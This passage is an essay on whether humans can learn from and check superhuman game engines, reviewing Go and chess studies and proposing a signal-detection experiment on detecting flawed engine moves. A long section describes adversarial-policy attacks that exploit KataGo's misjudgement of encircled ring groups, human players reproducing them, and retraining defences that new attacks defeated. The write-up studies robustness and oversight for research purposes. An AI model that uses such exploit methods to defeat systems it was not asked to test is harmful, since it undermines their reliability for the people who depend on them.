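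Shin and colleagues also tested whether the players had come up with the novel moves themselves. They had an AI program generate 600,000 moves by playing itself, added these to the record as if they had been played before the engines arrived, and recalculated which human moves were new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But 600,000 moves cover only about 10,000 sixty-move openings, and a professional who explores unusual lines with an engine will soon see moves that don't appear in any of them.

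The results of Choi and colleagues suggest that much of the learning took place in the opening. The younger players' additional improvement was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. If both figures are averages for the same games, the additional improvement after move 30 was about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of the figure for the first 30 moves. Players may have memorised openings, which could produce this pattern. Choi and colleagues offer another explanation, that players are most uncertain when the board is nearly empty, so they have the most to learn there.

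The grandmaster experiment distinguished learning from memorisation more clearly, because the players had to solve puzzles from positions they hadn't studied. The Go evidence is less clear but still suggests some learning beyond memorised sequences, mainly because of the gains in moves 21 to 50. Shin and colleagues call this internalising the engine's decision-making logic. It corresponds to what was called absorbing in the grandmasters' case, and a player who learns KataGo's logic this way may also learn its errors.

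### No similar jump among top chess players

Bilalić and colleagues expected AlphaZero to have improved professional chess, much as engines had quickly improved professional Go, and registered this hypothesis in advance. They analysed over 11.6 million decisions from the tournament games of the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 juniors, the top 20 seniors and their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of every game, which players at this level often know by heart, and compared the remaining moves with Stockfish 16's recommendations.

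Bilalić and colleagues found that the best players improved gradually over the four decades, with no jump after AlphaZero. Decision quality declined in 2020 and 2021, even though the similar Leela Chess Zero was already available. The researchers think shorter time limits and games played from home during the pandemic may have contributed. Juniors, however, improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading.

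Over the whole period, the accuracy of the top players had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. But two things that both improve over four decades will usually be correlated. Access to game databases and strong opponents also improved during those years.

The contrast with Go may be due to chess players having less left to learn from new engines. They had been training with superhuman engines since the mid-2000s, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the neural-network engines added less than 30 Elo points to what was already available. Go professionals, however, went abruptly from programs they could easily beat to programs they could never beat. The Go studies also included many players below the top 20. Choi and colleagues found that weaker players gained the most, although the best also improved.

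AlphaZero's influence may also not show up in average accuracy. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and began to favor sacrifices for long-term activity. He was then on a run of 125 tournament games without a loss, which lasted from July 2018 to October 2020. By the measures Bilalić and colleagues used, his decisions in 2018 and 2019 were among his best but not quite as good as in the early 2010s. He may have adopted a style that was no more accurate but was harder for humans to play against, or the change in style may have had little to do with the unbeaten run.

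The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta are more confident that AlphaZero changed human chess. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they treat AlphaZero's introduction as a shock from outside the chess world and claim the first causal evidence that such a system affects how people produce ideas. This need not conflict with the flat accuracy figures, since players can take up new ideas without making better decisions on average.

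The result of Bilalić and colleagues makes it harder to argue that access to AlphaZero's ideas has greatly improved top-level human chess. But it doesn't refute the grandmaster experiment, since positions like those in the puzzles may be too rare to affect average accuracy.

### Training against early chess computers

The first commercial chess computers were weaker than the best human players, but they were always available for a game. They arrived in Western Europe from 1977 but in the Soviet Union only around 1989. The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge attributes the delay to microchip shortages. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay to compare players who could train with a computer to those who could not. Its data covered over 20,000 players and over 500,000 tournament games, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition.

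Access to a computer improved the players' results, mainly because it gave them a training partner when human ones were scarce. In their discussion of the study, Choi and colleagues add that only players weaker than the computers benefited. They contrast this with Go, where the engines outplayed everyone and players of every level improved. The early chess computers also gave the player only one move, while modern Go programs show several candidates, a winning probability for each, and the likely continuation.

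Gaessler and Piezunka found that the computers didn't make the kinds of mistakes that people make, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes. This is probably the most relevant finding here for checking an engine, even though it concerns human errors rather than an engine's. It suggests that people learn to recognise a kind of mistake by meeting it in training, and that getting better at the game in general is not enough. The grandmasters studied solutions from which the researchers had tried to remove every mistake. If people also need to meet an engine's mistakes to recognise them, those solutions were poor preparation for noticing when AlphaZero goes wrong.

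### Help on demand and help at fixed moments

In these field studies, players chose when to consult a computer. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani controlled this in a trial with over 200 chess-club students. As Poulidis explains in INSEAD Knowledge, they randomly assigned the students to one of two versions of a twelve-week training program. An AI tutor gave both groups tips at key moments, but students in one group could also ask for help whenever they wanted.

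Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports gains of 30 per cent for students with help on demand and 64 per cent for students who received only the automatic tips. These are not percentages of puzzles solved, so they can't be compared directly with the grandmasters' 22-point gain. Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes the on-demand help as able to reveal the solution. The app included quizzes and test games as well as practice games against an engine.

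Students in the on-demand group seem to have had some idea of the problem. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 per cent picked no tips at all, more than chose any other option, according to Glessmer's (2026) summary of the study. Both groups still learned more than students who hadn't used the platform, but this comparison is less reliable than the main one because the outside students were not part of the random assignment and may have differed in motivation.

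The grandmasters' situation was more like that of the students with rationed help. They had to work out their own answer and commit to a move before they saw AlphaZero's solution, which was good for learning. But a person who supervises an engine at work would normally have its recommendation from the start and could ask for more at any time, so they may defer more and learn less than the grandmasters did.

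AI help doesn't always hinder learning, and when it does, unlimited access may not be the only reason. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) bases the finding in its title on a randomised experiment in higher education. The kind and timing of the help probably matter more than whether students have a tutor.

### Reasons instead of bare solutions

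AlphaZero gave the grandmasters moves without reasons, and some of their failures may have come from misunderstanding the point of a solution. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) gave chess players reasons derived from an engine's internal model of the task. They conclude that such reasons can teach people to perform better as well as explain what the system is doing.

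How much a supervisor benefits from explained advice depends on what happens when the advice is wrong. A reason such as "this retreat attacks an undefended pawn" shows the player what to check, so it could make a bad move easier to reject. It could equally make the move more persuasive, because the pawn really is undefended and the player may not look for the bishop that can protect it. Better performance with sound advice doesn't show which effect occurs. If the reasons are still on the screen during the test, better performance might not show learning either, since a player can follow well-explained advice without learning anything from it.

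Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, tried to teach people how to make decisions rather than give them individual answers. They used a machine to discover good planning strategies, then gave people feedback on how they had reached their decisions. In chess, this would mean telling a grandmaster that she had stopped calculating one move too early, or had spent eight minutes on the wrong candidate. Such feedback could help with checking, which depends on looking for the right refutation. But giving it requires observing how the student thinks and knowing what good thinking would look like, and AlphaZero's solutions provide neither.

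### When the engine marks the answers

The table compares the main studies with the grandmaster experiment.

| Study | People | Comparison | Measure of good play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Go professionals, 1950–2021 | Before and after superhuman engines | KataGo's win rates |
| Choi and colleagues | 1,241 Go professionals | Before and after Leela; younger and older players | Leela Zero's win rates; game results |
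| Bilalić and colleagues | Each year's top 20 chess players, juniors and seniors | Trends from 1985 to 2021 | Stockfish's evaluations |
| Gaessler and Piezunka | Over 20,000 chess players | With and without access to chess computers | Tournament performance |
| Knowledge at Wharton, on the trial by Poulidis and colleagues | Over 200 chess students | Random assignment to two kinds of help | Gains in performance |
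| Schut and colleagues | 4 chess grandmasters | Before and after teaching | AlphaZero's moves |

The studies of professional play have a large advantage over the grandmaster experiment because nobody filtered the ideas for teachability. Go players could study any of the engine's output, and on average they closed about 30 per cent of the gap to its best opening moves. That figure doesn't measure how much of the engine's knowledge they learned, because a few important ideas could account for most of the improvement. But it shows that people can learn useful things from a superhuman engine without researchers first selecting the lessons.

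An engine can overstate players' improvement if they trained with it. Suppose Leela Zero overestimates a corner move by 3 points, and the move is actually no better than the traditional one. A professional who plays the traditional move loses 3 points in the scoring. If the player then trains with Leela Zero and adopts its move, the loss disappears, although the player's chances of winning haven't changed. Choi and colleagues scored players with an engine that many of the players had trained with, so some of the measured gain could come from players copying the engine's moves without playing any better.

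Shin and colleagues reduce this problem by using KataGo, since its mistakes won't all be the same as Leela Zero's. But both programs learned by playing against themselves and may share some weaknesses. People can also come to agree with engines without copying them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 300 years of Go in which human moves gradually came to match those of a self-taught engine more often, long before anyone could have learned from one. The match rate then rose steeply after 2017. The earlier rise suggests that some of the engine's moves are simply good moves, which people were discovering for themselves.

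Game results measure improvement without relying on an engine's evaluations. Younger professionals won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones before Leela and 58.5 per cent afterwards. With statistical controls, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points and attribute about a fifth of it to better opening moves. This supports the view that the learning was real. But game results can only show that one group improved more than another. If every professional improved by the same amount, their win rates against each other would stay the same, and researchers would need something like an engine to detect the improvement.

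These studies measured how well people chose their own moves, so even a perfect measure of move quality wouldn't show whether they could check an engine's recommendations. Superhuman Go engines make mistakes, including some that people have learned to exploit, but the researchers didn't record whether players noticed bad recommendations during study. Tournament records can't distinguish a professional who rejected a faulty suggestion at home from one who never saw it.

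Some evidence suggests that professionals now leave more of the judging to engines. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player in 2020, recalled in an interview that players used to replay their games together and argue over which move had been the mistake. After engines came out, he said, "this replay and discussion by players became almost meaningless". Choi and colleagues quote him to show how engines teach. He says engines greatly improved his play, and he may still question their evaluations when he studies alone. But those discussions gave players practice in judging moves without seeing an engine's evaluation, which is the skill a supervisor would need when the evaluation is wrong.

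## Go players who learned to beat a superhuman engine

KataGo, the engine that Shin and colleagues used to score professionals' moves, misjudges one kind of position so badly that a beginner might see the mistake. In 2022 a computer program learned to exploit this weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then studied the program's games and beat several superhuman engines without computer help. Unlike the grandmasters, who had to find AlphaZero's moves, Pelrine had to win, so his success doesn't depend on an engine's evaluation of his play.

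### A program trained against KataGo

Wang, Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues describe how they trained the program, which they call an adversary, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

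When KataGo played without search, the first adversary got it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. The table shows how often the second adversary beat KataGo without that rule. A visit is one simulation in the tree search, and the researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move.

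| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary itself plays Go poorly. Tony Wang, a novice who co-wrote the paper, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not winning through general strength.

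### Why a ring of stones looks safe

In Go, connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and takes it off the board.

The adversary starts with a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. The ring is running out of liberties, but KataGo doesn't defend it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

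Wang and colleagues analyse a game in which KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189. They think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo didn't, and it could not recover in the 109 moves that followed.

The ring itself seems to cause the error. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues constructed a position on a small board, then swapped one stone to break the ring. Black was winning in both versions. An engine they had trained gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average with the ring intact, and 1.7 per cent with it broken.

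KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information around the ring-shaped group and can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu says this explanation is probably right in outline but "definitely it's not proven".

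Wu's explanation is plausible because KataGo's convolutional network passes information across the board in short steps. But the engine that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness, even though it used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They now suspect the training method. An engine that only plays itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

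### From the program's games to a human strategy

Pelrine was about a 6-dan amateur. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares that rank to an international master in chess, who is a strong player but well below the level of the four grandmasters.

He learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games. He sets up a small group, gets the engine to surround it, surrounds that ring, and makes the capture unavoidable before the engine starts to defend. He also has to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. He called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

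Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS. With so few games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his win rate is 68 to almost 100 per cent. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, extra moves at the start that would let a top professional beat almost anyone. Against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games. *Human games* also lists wins against KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, but these are single examples, so they don't give a win rate.

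The adversary did much worse against Leela Zero, winning only 8 of 132 games. It had trained only against KataGo and kept predicting KataGo's replies. The win rates aren't directly comparable, because Leela Zero searched more deeply in those games than in Pelrine's nine. But a player who had memorised the adversary's moves would have struggled against an engine that answers them differently, so Pelrine had apparently learned what makes a ring vulnerable.

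Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the strategy against KataGo, Leela Zero and three more engines, so the finding doesn't depend on a single player, who was also a co-author.

### Evidence that doesn't come from an engine

The rules of Go determine whether a player has captured a ring and who has won, regardless of an engine's evaluation. In the game that ended with the mistake at move 189, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. The scoring method of Choi and colleagues, which compares moves with an engine's estimates, would have marked the adversary down heavily for its opening even though it won. The chess study's scoring by agreement would also miss such errors in the engine's evaluation.

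Luck can't explain Pelrine's results either. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits has a rating of 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. By the Elo formula, that player would score about 2 points in 100 games against KataGo, and Pelrine was not close to that player's level.

A win proves that the engine made a mistake but not where. To find the mistakes, one of the researchers, a Go expert, studied games that KataGo had lost and identified the last position in each game from which it could still have won. Ten of these positions came from games in which KataGo had used 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a correct move in eight of them. Five other positions came from games in which it had used a million visits, and in all five it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

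This comes close to checking, because a person could name a good move the engine had missed and give a reason others could verify on the board. But the expert knew how the games had ended and looked for positions with a clear right and wrong move. Finding the same mistakes without knowing which games contained any would be harder.

Game results also don't always show an engine's errors. In the one game that Pelrine lost to JBXKata005, the bot made the same mistake as in the other 14 games and he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

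### Retraining and new attacks

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against a retrained KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues studied three defences: Wu's continued retraining, nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, and the transformer engine. They then trained a new adversary against each defended engine.

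| Defended engine | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer engine | not given | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because each engine faced a different adversary and some adversaries had more training than others. The May 2024 version of KataGo, for example, may be no easier to beat than the version before it.

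These attacks end in either a large win or a large loss. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website, lists ten games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits. The adversary won three of them by between 115 and 134 points and lost the other seven by between 183 and 282.

Both kinds of retraining worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on but failed against slightly different ones, such as rings that were larger or had a different group inside. Tseng and colleagues believe that a person who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against all of them. For this one type of error, people seem to generalise from examples better than KataGo did.

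The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether 2026 engines still have the weakness. Resistance to the known attacks would not prove that it is gone, since KataGo became resistant to the original adversary in 2023 and then lost to a modified one.

### The same source, a different lesson

The grandmasters and Pelrine both learned machine-made ideas by studying examples, without a machine explaining them in words. The grandmasters studied examples that were meant to be sound, while Pelrine studied whole games in which a superhuman engine made a decisive mistake. His success fits the evidence from early chess computers that people learn to exploit a kind of mistake by encountering it in training.

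Pelrine could also test his understanding against the engine, which the grandmasters could not do with AlphaZero. One of the later ring attacks took him over 20 attempts against KataGo at 512 visits, while another worked on the third try at 4,096 visits. He learned from each failure how KataGo would respond.

The weakness was partly known before a machine found it. Wu writes in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the problem with rings came to light in 2020 or 2021, and that he found it in other engines too. He describes editing positions, for example by adding a connection or removing a liberty, to see which changes led to the wrong evaluation. Wang and colleagues didn't know about this when they trained the adversary, and they say nobody had known that players could exploit the weakness consistently.

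People can also construct positions that an engine misjudges. Michael Dennis, another co-author, devised one for KataGo that inspired the project. The paper includes a hand-made example in which Black can always win by connecting its groups. When KataGo plays both sides from that position, Black loses 40 per cent of the time. The adversary added a reliable way to reach a misjudged position from an empty board, against an opponent that was trying to win.

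### Exploiting an error and rejecting a bad move

Beating an engine takes different skills from supervising one, as another attack by Tseng and colleagues, the "gift" attack, shows. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The loss can decide the game. The adversary won 91 per cent of its games this way against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

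Pelrine copied this attack successfully only when KataGo played without search. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because he had to make giving away the stones attractive enough for KataGo to do it, without prompting the search to look a move or two further. Yet the researchers say a human in KataGo's place would not offer the stones. A player could therefore be good at rejecting this bad move but unable to win a game by provoking it, and counting only wins would not measure that ability.

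Conversely, a player might win by following the steps of a ring attack without being able to tell a doomed ring from a safe one. Distrusting every ring would not be enough to tell them apart, because some are safe, including one in Wang and colleagues' analysis of KataGo's network.

Knowing when to check the engine's play is even harder. Tseng and colleagues call an engine human-robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the engines they tested met this standard, since an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time. But their definition assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. A supervisor without that help would have to pick out one bad move among 200 or more, while the engine's estimated chance of winning is close to 100%.

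Pelrine built the rings himself, so he knew where the engine's mistake would come. His wins show that a person can understand a superhuman engine's error well enough to exploit it repeatedly, but not how well he would judge an unfamiliar recommendation that might be wrong for some other reason.

Many amateurs and professionals have analysed their games with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their program did. This is only weak evidence that those users couldn't have caught the error, because rings are rare in ordinary games and most users probably never saw one cause KataGo to recommend a bad move.

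## What an experiment on checking would have to measure

None of the chess and Go studies had people sort a mixture of engine moves into good and bad. An experiment on checking could do this with the same kind of puzzles the grandmasters solved. Before and after teaching, players would judge an engine's recommendations, about half of which would be mistakes.

### One position, two answers

A player first studies the position without help and writes down the move she would play. She then sees the engine's recommendation, its evaluation and its main continuation, and accepts or rejects the move. If she rejects it, she has to show a reply that refutes it or name a better move.

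The researchers can score the first answer as an ordinary puzzle and still report a learning gain. In positions where the engine is wrong, the first answer also shows how often the player would have made the same mistake unprompted. If that rate rises after the teaching, she has learned some of the engine's errors along with its ideas.

Flawed recommendations are best drawn from mistakes that an engine really makes. Researchers could run Leela Chess Zero for a second on each of many thousands of positions, then have both it and Stockfish analyze each of its doubtful choices for several hours. A move might count as sound if it lowers the winning probability by less than 2 percentage points, and as flawed if it lowers it by at least 10, the threshold that Choi and colleagues used for serious errors in Go. Dropping the moves in between would be safest. In positions with seven or fewer pieces,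 a tablebase can show whether a move is flawed, meaning that it turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss.

Researchers could also try to produce mistakes by changing one detail of a sound puzzle, such as the position of Black's h-pawn before the queen sacrifice. But a strong engine will usually judge the changed position correctly, so they would have to invent the bad recommendation and its supporting line themselves. Invented recommendations test whether a player can resist a misleading adviser, which is worth knowing but should be scored separately. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues mention evidence that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to mislead a network. A search for such changes might find altered positions that the engine actually misjudges.

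The flawed moves have to look as good as the sound ones. If most of the flawed moves were greedy captures and most of the sound ones were quiet, a player could do well by distrusting captures. The researchers should therefore match the two sets for type of move, stage of the game and the engine's stated evaluation.

### Sensitivity

The simplest score is the number of correct judgements, but it can rise either because a player has become better at telling good moves from bad or because she has become more willing to approve moves. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately.

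Suppose each recommendation gives the player an impression of how sound it is. The impressions vary, and on average the sound moves make a better one. She accepts every move whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impressions of sound and flawed moves, in standard deviations, in line with the definition in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Researchers estimate it from the share of sound moves she accepts, $H$, and the share of flawed moves she accepts, $F$:

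$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The second quantity, $c$, describes the threshold and is negative for a player who tends to accept and positive for one who tends to reject.

In the invented results below, a player judges 20 sound and 20 flawed moves before the teaching. The other two rows show how she might do afterwards if she had only absorbed the engine's ideas, and if she had learned to check them.

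| | Sound moves accepted, of 20 | Flawed moves accepted, of 20 | Correct judgements, of 40 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 12 | 8 | 24 | 0.51 | 0 |
| After, absorbing | 18 | 16 | 22 | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| After, checking | 16 | 4 | 32 | 1.68 | 0 |

A test with only sound moves would use just the first column of numbers, where absorbing scores better, 18 to 16. Including flawed moves reverses the order, because a player who has absorbed the engine's taste likes its mistakes almost as much as its good moves. Her d′ is slightly lower than before, and nearly all of the change is in her threshold.

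If a player accepts all 20 sound moves, $z(H)$ is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 per cent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's guesses about whether a teammate is an AI.

Not every shift of the threshold is a failure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people taking advice from an AI, concludes that a tendency to accept improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. A grandmaster who wants to win games should accept nearly everything a modern engine recommends. In the experiment, where half of the recommendations are flawed, the same habit would lead players to accept nearly all of the flawed ones, so they should know the proportion in advance.

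The even split makes d′ easier to estimate but is very unlike real supervision. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 were flawed, only about 4 per cent of the rejections by the player in the bottom row would be right. A separate session with rare mistakes would show whether players stay alert when almost every recommendation is good.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Research on how people use AI advice has had a similar problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI can both hide a change in how much evidence people want before they accept its output. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures agreement with the agreement fraction, the share of a person's decisions that match the system's. In the invented example, it would be 34 out of 40 for absorbing and 20 out of 40 for checking.

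Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that start from the person's own first decision:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, then followed correct advice}}{\text{wrong at first, received correct advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right at first, then rejected wrong advice}}{\text{right at first, received wrong advice}}$$

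RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Somebody who always defers to the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while somebody who never changes their mind scores 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or just had the same opinion.

These measures suit the two-answer procedure well, but they discard a lot of data in chess. If a player's own first choice was sound in only 8 of the 20 positions with a flawed recommendation, her RSR is calculated from just those 8 judgements. The measures also count bad advice as rejected only when the player returns to a correct answer. A player who sees that the engine's move is bad has succeeded as a supervisor, even if she can't find a good one.

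An invented case in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) shows how two people can be equally good at checking an AI but reach different accuracy with its help. Avery and Blake classify images with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time, and both can always tell when it is right. Alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50. With the AI, Avery reaches 82 per cent and Blake 55. An experiment on checking should therefore report d′ as its main result, alongside RAIR, RSR and the puzzle score.

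Fok and Weld also object to any measure that grades people by outcomes. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent, relying on the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right. This is a good objection to using such measures as a guide to behaviour, but it matters less here because the experiment measures an ability. They also object that two identical loan applicants can have different outcomes, but this doesn't apply to chess, because the same move in the same position is always sound or always flawed.

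Players' opinions of the teaching can't replace any of these scores. The experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found no correlation between what people learned and how competent they felt. People who relied too much on the AI enjoyed the task slightly more. These results are a reason not to give much weight to the grandmasters' praise.

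### What each group of players would study

The grandmaster experiment had one group, so practice and priming could explain part of the gain. Four groups would separate these explanations. All of them would take the same tests and, between tests, spend an hour on the same number of positions.

| What players receive during the hour | What may change their scores |
|---|---|
| Puzzles for a concept, with AlphaZero's solutions | Practice, expecting odd moves, general lessons from AlphaZero, the concept |
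| Random positions from AlphaZero's games, with its solutions | Practice, expecting odd moves, general lessons from AlphaZero |
| Positions from the first test without solutions, and a warning to expect odd moves | Practice, expecting odd moves |
| Positions from the first test without solutions | Practice |

Each row adds one explanation to the row below it, so the difference between neighbouring rows estimates the effect of that explanation. Schut and colleagues used random positions as a comparison when testing the student network, but not when testing people. They took those positions from AlphaZero's own games, because it plays better, and chose ones with a meaningful plan. A comparison with human players should use positions chosen the same way, since players could find dull positions less instructive for reasons unrelated to concepts.

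A player warned to expect odd moves might score higher on the puzzles and lower on d′. The warning is good advice for finding AlphaZero's solutions, but it may also make her accept an odd blunder.

Another group worth adding would study the concept together with cases where it fails, such as the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7. Evidence from early chess computers and KataGo suggests that players need to see an engine's mistakes to recognise them. If so, this group should have the highest d′, even if its puzzle score is no better than that of players who saw only sound examples.

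### Choosing concepts and scheduling tests

To estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, the new experiment should include a random sample of concepts from before the filters and keep the filtered concepts as a separate set. If people learned 9 of 30 unfiltered concepts, the estimate would be 30 per cent, give or take 16 points. Even that precision would require testing each concept on several players, so that the researchers could tell whether it was learnable.

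Differences in difficulty between the two tests are easier to deal with. Half the players take set A before the teaching and set B after it, and the other half take them in the opposite order. If B is easier, it raises the later scores of one half and the earlier scores of the other, so the effect cancels out.

A third set, given several weeks later, would show whether the gains last. A general readiness to look for odd moves might wear off within days, while an idea that a player has understood should last longer. Nobody has measured this for AlphaZero's concepts. The delayed test also matters in practice because a supervisor can't take an hour's lesson before every decision. The researchers would rotate the three sets across the three test dates.

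### How many players it would take

Suppose practice and priming account for half of the grandmasters' gain. Players in a comparison group would then rise from 25 to 36 per cent, while taught players rise to 47. The number of puzzles needed in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 per cent level, is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(0.47 \times 0.53 + 0.36 \times 0.64\big)}{(0.47 - 0.36)^2} \approx 310$$

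At 12 puzzles each, that is 26 players per group. The formula assumes that puzzle results are independent, but results from the same player tend to be correlated. The sample therefore has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of puzzles per player and $\rho$ is the correlation between one player's results. A correlation of 0.05 raises the requirement to about 40 players per group, or 160 across four groups, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 55 per group.

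A different arrangement would need fewer people. Half of the players would study concepts A, B and C, the other half would study D, E and F, and everyone would take tests on all six. Researchers would compare each player's score on the concepts she studied with her score on those she didn't, so her general strength or a bad day would affect both. Priming should also raise both. But teaching may spill over to other concepts, as it did for the student network, and the comparison would then understate what people learned.

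The number of players needed to detect a rise in d′ depends on the size of the rise. A rise of 0.5 is roughly the change from accepting 12 sound and 8 flawed moves to accepting 14 and 6. To detect that rise against a group with no change, the researchers would need about 21 players per group, each judging 40 positions before the teaching and 40 after. If players also differed in how much they learned, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the researchers would need about 37 per group.

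Even so, results for individuals would remain uncertain. With 40 judgements in each test, the rise from 0.51 to 1.68 in the example falls just short of conventional statistical significance, despite its size. Judging all 80 positions at ten minutes each would take more than 13 hours, and few leading grandmasters will give that much time to an experiment.

### Whether weaker players could stand in

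Strong amateurs are far more numerous than grandmasters, and experimenters could reproduce the grandmasters' situation by choosing a suitable engine. The gap between a player rated 2000 and an engine rated 3000 is 1,000 points, the same as between a grandmaster rated 2800 and an engine rated 3800. This is sandwiching in its original form, with amateurs as supervisors and grandmasters available to help mark the answers.

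An experiment with amateurs can't reproduce the novelty of the ideas. An amateur who learns a plan from an engine may be learning something that any grandmaster could have taught her, with the help of books and a vocabulary that people have developed over centuries. If teaching improved amateurs' checking, that would show that people can learn to check a much stronger player, but it would be weaker evidence about ideas that even the best human players don't know.

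Weaker players may also react differently to the same material. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that give examples with explanations that point out important features. Among high-ability participants, those shown examples followed correct advice more often but were somewhat worse at rejecting wrong advice. The statistical evidence for both effects was weak, and the increase in following correct advice didn't appear among low-ability participants. A result from amateurs could therefore be too high or too low for grandmasters.

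Researchers could sensibly run the full experiment with strong amateurs first, then repeat the two most informative conditions with as many grandmasters as will take part. If a dozen grandmasters showed the same pattern, researchers could reasonably rely on the larger amateur sample for the details.

### Explanations that a person can verify

It is doubtful that teaching will raise d′ at all, given how rarely explanations have helped people use AI advice. Fok and Weld collected 29 tests of such explanations. People and AI together clearly did better than either alone in five of them. In all five, including the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, the explanation let the person verify the answer. Another 21 tests showed no such benefit, and in the remaining three, the AI's answer and its stated confidence worked as well without an explanation.

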